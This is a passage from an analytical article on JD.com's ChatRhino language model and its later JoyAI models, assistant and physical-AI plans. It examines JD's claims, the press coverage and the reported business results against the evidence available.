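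"Security" is even vaguer, partly because the Chinese word, 安全, covers both protection from attack and safety in general. The English announcement specifies only that clients could use ChatRhino securely "both on-cloud and off-cloud". Off the cloud, a client could presumably run the model on its own machines and keep customer records in-house, which a bank or hospital would have good reason to want. But a model on a private server can still invent a drug dose or follow malicious instructions hidden in a document. Wang and Yang reported no safety tests for either kind of failure, and no benchmark scores.

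### Outside tests

JD could have tested ChatRhino on C-Eval or SuperCLUE, two benchmarks for Chinese-language models released in May 2023. Its researchers had entered Vega in an English benchmark in 2022. Finet's Chinese account of the launch gives no scores for ChatRhino either.

Outside results for ChatRhino from 2023 or 2024 are hard to find. In August 2023, *人工智能大模型体验报告2.0* (新华社研究院, 2023), from the research institute of the state news agency Xinhua, used 500 questions to compare Chinese models with university-educated people. Its summary praised models from iFlytek, Baidu, SenseTime and Zhipu AI. In January 2024, *中文语境下的人工智能大语言模型评测* (Jiang, Li and Miao, 2024) tested 14 leading models through APIs on language, specialist subjects, and safety and responsibility. JD did not plan to open ChatRhino to companies until early 2024, so outside testers may have had no access to it.

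JD held that a language model for business should be judged by its results at work. He Xiaodong told the summit that JD had launched later than its rivals because it preferred specialised models to a general one, TechNode reported. JD still held this view in September 2026, when it wrote in *When AI Adapts to People* that real workflows and everyday life are the ultimate measure of a model's value. This is reasonable, since exam scores are a poor guide to whether a model can sort out a refund. But results at work also need a comparison. JD could have sent half of its customer-service chats to ChatRhino and half to the older chatbot, then counted how many customers in each group had to ask again. With JD's traffic, this test would probably have taken a few days.

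## How was the launch received, and what did JD deliver afterwards?

Most coverage of ChatRhino in July 2023 repeated what JD said about it, and independent criticism is hard to find. A year later, tens of thousands of merchants on JD's site were using tools that JD credited to its large models. JD switched from the ChatRhino name to JoyAI in 2025. By the end of 2026 it was promoting robots, selling access to rivals' models and testing an assistant for consumers.

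### Press and market reaction

Bloomberg emphasised business use and added one fact from outside JD's announcement: the company's shares had risen by as much as 6.2% in Hong Kong. This was a high during trading, since one version of the article was last updated at 2.31 p.m., before the market closed. Bloomberg did not attribute the rise to ChatRhino or compare it with the wider market, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the model. Caixin Global and BNN Bloomberg ran the same Bloomberg article, so their coverage is not independent.

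TechNode called ChatRhino a "vertical" model, meaning one for particular industries, and noted that it came a few months after Alibaba's and Baidu's. He Xiaodong attributed the delay to a preference for specialised models, which explains the kind of model JD built better than its timing. According to Zeng and 张, JD planned to start with a general model built from its internal practice, so it still had to do much of the work its rivals had done. A late change of direction is also an unlikely reason for the delay, because JD had started researching language models in 2020, according to He Xiaodong's remarks reported by Finet.

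Other outlets added less. Finet used JD's phrase "industrial genes" three times and treated the company's data as a natural advantage. Marketing-Interactive's *JD.com unveils large language model to drive innovations across industries* followed the press release closely, but attributed the claims to the release. China Economic Review, summarising a South China Morning Post report, showed doubt only by writing that ChatRhino "purportedly" offered targeted solutions.

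The closest thing to an outside judgement came from Zhang Xiaorong, a commentator cited by Zeng and 张. Zhang said foreign companies were concentrating on general models, while most Chinese ones, "limited to various conditions", were developing models for particular industries. On this view, specialisation was partly a response to constraints, whereas JD presented it as a preference. Zhang did not name the conditions, but access to advanced chips is an obvious candidate.

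### Did JD keep to its timetable?

It is unclear whether the development platform opened in August 2023 as planned, but it was running by February 2025. The second step was to improve ChatRhino in complex industrial settings by the end of 2023. JD set no measurable target for this, so it is hard to judge whether the company succeeded.

The promise to open the model to outside businesses in early 2024 is more important, and JD seems to have kept it only in part. By July 2024, many outside merchants were using AI tools on JD's platform, but these were finished tools, and supplying them is much easier than getting a bank or manufacturer to build on the model. Liu, who reviewed JD's progress that month for the financial news site Wallstreetcn, wrote that JD Health offered products to hospitals and enterprises but did not name a customer.

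It is also unclear whether or when JD registered ChatRhino with China's internet regulator. According to the Guangzhou city government's guide to filing algorithms and large models, a provider files its model with the provincial regulator, which passes the application to the national regulator. The national regulator then publishes the filing number. A company that builds a public service on someone else's filed model goes through a separate registration.

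By mid-2024 JD's digital presenters were talking to shoppers, which seems to count as a service to the public under the Interim Measures. But sales pitches for products such as shampoo may not influence public opinion enough to require a filing.

### What merchants used

Liu called digital presenters the most representative application of JD's large model. JD began using them on a large scale during its "618" shopping festival in June 2024. By July they had appeared in the livestreams of more than 5,000 brands, with a total gross merchandise value of nearly 10 billion (almost certainly yuan, though Liu did not state the currency).

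A year earlier, JD's digital presenters had generated about RMB800 million in sales in some 4,000 rooms. If the two counts are comparable, the number of rooms rose by a quarter and average sales per room rose tenfold, to around RMB2 million. Better presenters may explain some of this increase, but so may bigger brands or more hours on air. A digital presenter needs speech and video software as well as a language model, so even a real increase in sales would not show how much ChatRhino contributed.

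JD's figures for automated sales calls are more useful because they have a baseline. Compared with ordinary voice calls, Liu reported, AI calls raised the conversion rate (the share of people who went on to buy) by over 70% and GMV by over 290%. These two numbers fit together only if something else changed as well. For the same number of calls:

GMV = calls × conversion rate × average spending per buyer

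GMV rose to 3.9 times its old level and conversion to 1.7 times, which implies that buyers spent about 2.3 times as much on average. The more likely explanations are that merchants used the AI calls for different customers or more expensive goods, or that the two figures came from different campaigns, though better conversations could also have persuaded people to spend more.

Over 90,000 merchants were also using JD's models to make marketing material, such as product images, "at zero cost". This wide use suggests that the tools were convenient, but it is weaker evidence of their value, since merchants will try a free tool that they would not pay for.

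In health care, JD was working on pre-diagnosis services, an assistant for doctors and medication reminders for patients. Wang Guoxin, who led JD Health's algorithm department, said in Liu's article that the past year's work had included "extensively applying personal data" alongside the model's general knowledge. His remark makes JD's silence in 2023 about how it handled customer data look more important. Liu was favourable overall but concluded that JD's use of large models was still at an early stage and that future income from them was uncertain.

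The presenters have since become much more widely used. By August 2026 they had served more than 80,000 merchants, according to 商's (2026) article for NetEase's technology section, *竞争进入下半场，京东如何用产业场景验证AI价值？* JD's own *From Tokens to AI-Powered Shopping* put the number at over 100,000 in November. It also reported that the presenters generated over RMB1.8 billion in GMV across more than 14 million hours of livestreaming during that autumn's Singles' Day promotion.

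That is only about RMB130 in orders per hour, before subtracting the cost of the goods. Few merchants could afford a human presenter with sales that low. The main benefit is probably that software can keep a livestream going when hardly anyone is watching, and JD reported more than 3.6 million orders from the presenters late at night or early in the morning. This supports JD's claim that the presenters reduce costs, but it is not evidence that they are especially persuasive.

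### From ChatRhino to JoyAI

JD introduced the JoyAI name for its language model at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in July 2025 (zhangxinyue, *JD.com Advances Embodied AI at WAIC 2025*, 2025). The article described JoyAI as an upgrade of the Yanxi model but didn't explain the new name, which was most likely chosen for branding. At the same event, JD released JoyAgent, an open-source platform for software agents, and launched JoyInside, which puts conversational AI into toys, robots and other devices.

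The new name also covers multiple models, which by then ranged from 3 billion to 750 billion parameters, whereas JD had presented ChatRhino as a single model. It is unclear whether JD continued training ChatRhino or built the new models from scratch.

JD has disclosed far more about one of the later models, *JoyAI-LLM Flash*, than it ever did about ChatRhino:

| | ChatRhino (2023) | JoyAI-LLM Flash (2026) |
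|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 100 billion, possibly rounded | 48.9 billion |
| Parameters active per token | Not disclosed | 2.7 billion, or about 3.2 billion with embeddings |
| Training text | Not disclosed | 20.7 trillion tokens |
| Sources | 70% general, 30% from JD | Web pages, code, PDF documents, synthetic text |
| Benchmark scores | None at launch | Published beside those of Alibaba's Qwen models |
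| Parameters available to download | No known release | Yes |

JoyAI-LLM Flash is a mixture-of-experts model. Most of its layers contain 256 small networks, called experts, and use eight of them for each token, plus one more that is always active. If ChatRhino used all of its 100 billion parameters on every token, it needed roughly 37 times as much computing per token as JoyAI-LLM Flash does. JD's model card on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, recommends the newer model for uses where "cost per query must remain minimal", a practical concern for a retailer answering millions of routine questions.

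The published scores are mixed, which makes them more credible. Before fine-tuning, JoyAI-LLM Flash scored 78.1 on MATH, a set of competition problems, against 56.0 for a Qwen3.5 model with 35 billion parameters. On a test of handling very long texts, it scored 77.0 and the Qwen model scored 88.3. Anyone can download JoyAI-LLM Flash and repeat these tests, which outsiders could not do with ChatRhino.

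The change in training data is more striking. In 2023 JD presented its supply-chain data as ChatRhino's main advantage. The four main sources for JoyAI-LLM Flash include no such data, and its PDF collection favours science, medicine, education and law over retail or logistics. JD's engineers also relied on rivals' models to prepare the text:

- DeepSeek V3.2 wrote solutions to science and mathematics problems, and the engineers kept those that matched a known answer or the majority of attempts.
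- Zhipu's GLM-4.6 played the agent in simulated conversations that required software tools.
- Alibaba's Qwen models filtered web pages and graded code.

In the third of four pre-training stages, synthetic text made up more than 60% of the tokens. The engineers fine-tuned the model on answers from people, from a larger JD model called JoyAI-LLM Pro, and from DeepSeek, Alibaba and OpenAI models.

JD evidently no longer thinks that every base model needs a large share of supply-chain data. Its business data could still be useful, because JoyAI-LLM Flash is a general model, JD could add retail or logistics data when adapting it, and a description of the "main" sources may omit smaller ones. The benchmarks in the technical report mostly test general knowledge, mathematics, code and the use of tools, so a buyer can learn little from them about whether the model is better at work in JD's industries.

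### Physical AI

JD released seven foundation models in the first part of 2026, up to July, according to 钛媒体's *京东系统披露JoyAI模型矩阵，开源人类视角数据集*. The JoyAI family now covered speech, images, video and robots as well as text. JD's theme at JDDiscovery in September was "physical AI", meaning AI that acts through robots, vehicles and other machines. Caixin's *JD.com Unveils AI Logistics Push With 100,000-Chip Cluster, Millions of Robots* (2026) reported that this focus set JD apart from Alibaba and Tencent, and that JD was dealing with its first quarterly revenue decline.

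JD kept much of its 2023 argument. It still described a flywheel between its operations and its models, and it still planned to improve its own supply chain before offering the results to others, according to 财经网's *打造10万卡国产算力集群推出JoyAI世界模型，京东发布物理AI建设最新成果* (2026), which the site's disclaimer identifies as company publicity. JD also kept JD Health's Jingyi Qianxun and announced version 3.0 at the summit. This is apparently the same model that JD's English post, *From AI Models to the Physical World* (2026), called JoyAI-Med 3.0.

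However, JD now needs a different kind of data. Its 2023 pitch relied on text and records that its businesses had already produced. For robots, JD Cloud plans within two years to collect more than 10 million hours of video of people performing real tasks, which would take 10,000 people each recording 500 hours a year. Product descriptions don't show how hard a robotic arm should grip a box, so JD has to gather much of this material deliberately.

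JD has built a cluster of 10,000 domestic chips with the Chinese chipmaker Moore Threads and other partners, and plans one of 100,000. Its 2021 cluster used Nvidia's design. JD Logistics intends to buy 3 million robots, 1 million driverless vehicles and 100,000 drones over five years. JD reported that its robot-control model succeeded in 96.7% of attempts across several logistics tasks. At that rate, about one attempt in 30 fails, so a large warehouse could still need many people to deal with the failures.

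JD also reported spending RMB7.3 billion on research and development in the second quarter of 2026, up 37.7% from a year earlier. This was 2.1% of revenue, up from 1.5%. The figures cover all of JD's research and do not separate out spending on language models.

### Selling rivals' models

In July 2025, He Xiaodong warned against making a business of selling tokens, the units in which developers charge for access to their models. He compared it to competition in smart speakers, which he thought had turned into a price war and made the products worse, zhangxinyue reported. He said JD should instead earn money from products that use AI. In August 2026, 商 likewise wrote that JD was not trying to build a business selling models or access to them.

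By that November, JD had opened online marketplaces for tokens and software subscriptions, selling packages from its own cloud business alongside those from DeepSeek, Zhipu, ByteDance, MiniMax, Kimi and Alibaba's Qwen. JD reported that token-package sales rose more than tenfold during the Singles' Day promotion, but it did not give the starting level. It also gave away over a billion tokens in one hour, though at a hypothetical price of RMB5 per million, a billion tokens would cost only RMB5,000.

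This is less of a reversal than it seems, because he was warning against a strategy for companies that develop models, and a retailer can earn money from whichever model its customers choose. But JD Cloud was also selling tokens, and JD gave buyers of certain laptops a starter package from its cloud, advertised as access to "mainstream open-source AI models". In 2023 JD had wanted companies to choose its model because of its industrial data, but now it was also willing to sell them other developers' models.

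### The JoyAI assistant

On 1 December 2026, JD opened an invitation-only public test of a personal assistant, also called JoyAI. Users can ask it to shop, order meals, book travel or arrange a cleaner, and it compares prices, places the order and follows up on it. 钛媒体's *京东JoyAI开启邀请制公测，接入京东全业务及第三方服务* reported that the assistant also connects to outside services such as Didi, McDonald's and Luckin Coffee. It was available on the web and Android, and the iOS version was still under review. 第一财经's *京东JoyAI开启邀请制公测* (2026) reported that JD described it as an AI double that can get things done.

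JD already had AI products for consumers before this test. Shoppers had used a JoyAI app during Singles' Day, and JD's main shopping app had a separate assistant called Dongdong. But the test is a clear departure from 2023, when JD offered ChatRhino only to businesses. Cao Peng complained then about models that were toys for chatting, a complaint that doesn't apply to an assistant that books a cleaner.

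智东西's *有记忆还会打电话！京东掏出AI管家，靠它安排一日三餐靠谱吗？* (2026) describes one of the first hands-on tests of JoyAI. The reviewer asked it to organise a hotpot dinner for the following evening by inviting two friends, asking what they could not eat, having the flat cleaned and buying the ingredients. JoyAI phoned one friend and contacted the other through that friend's AI assistant. It learned that the first friend disliked coriander and chose food without it.

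The reviewer concluded that JoyAI had accurately met every requirement, which is too generous. JoyAI made two sensible compromises on what the reviewer had asked for. It booked a cleaner for the day after the dinner because none was free before it, and it ordered a ready-made hotpot set instead of separate ingredients.

In a second test, JoyAI read the reviewer's medical check-up report, planned a week of meals and listed follow-up appointments. It then remembered the health information and used it to choose takeaway food. This is convenient, but it meant a shopping service now held a record of the reviewer's medical results, and the reviewer did not mention asking a doctor to check the advice.

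智东西 made a better case for JD when it compared JoyAI with Muse, a personal assistant from Meta. Amazon had blocked Muse from collecting product information and checking out on its site. JD does not need a competitor's permission to use its own shop, couriers and cleaners, and it can change those services to suit the assistant. That advantage comes from owning the supply chain, and JD would keep it even if the assistant ran on a rival's language model.
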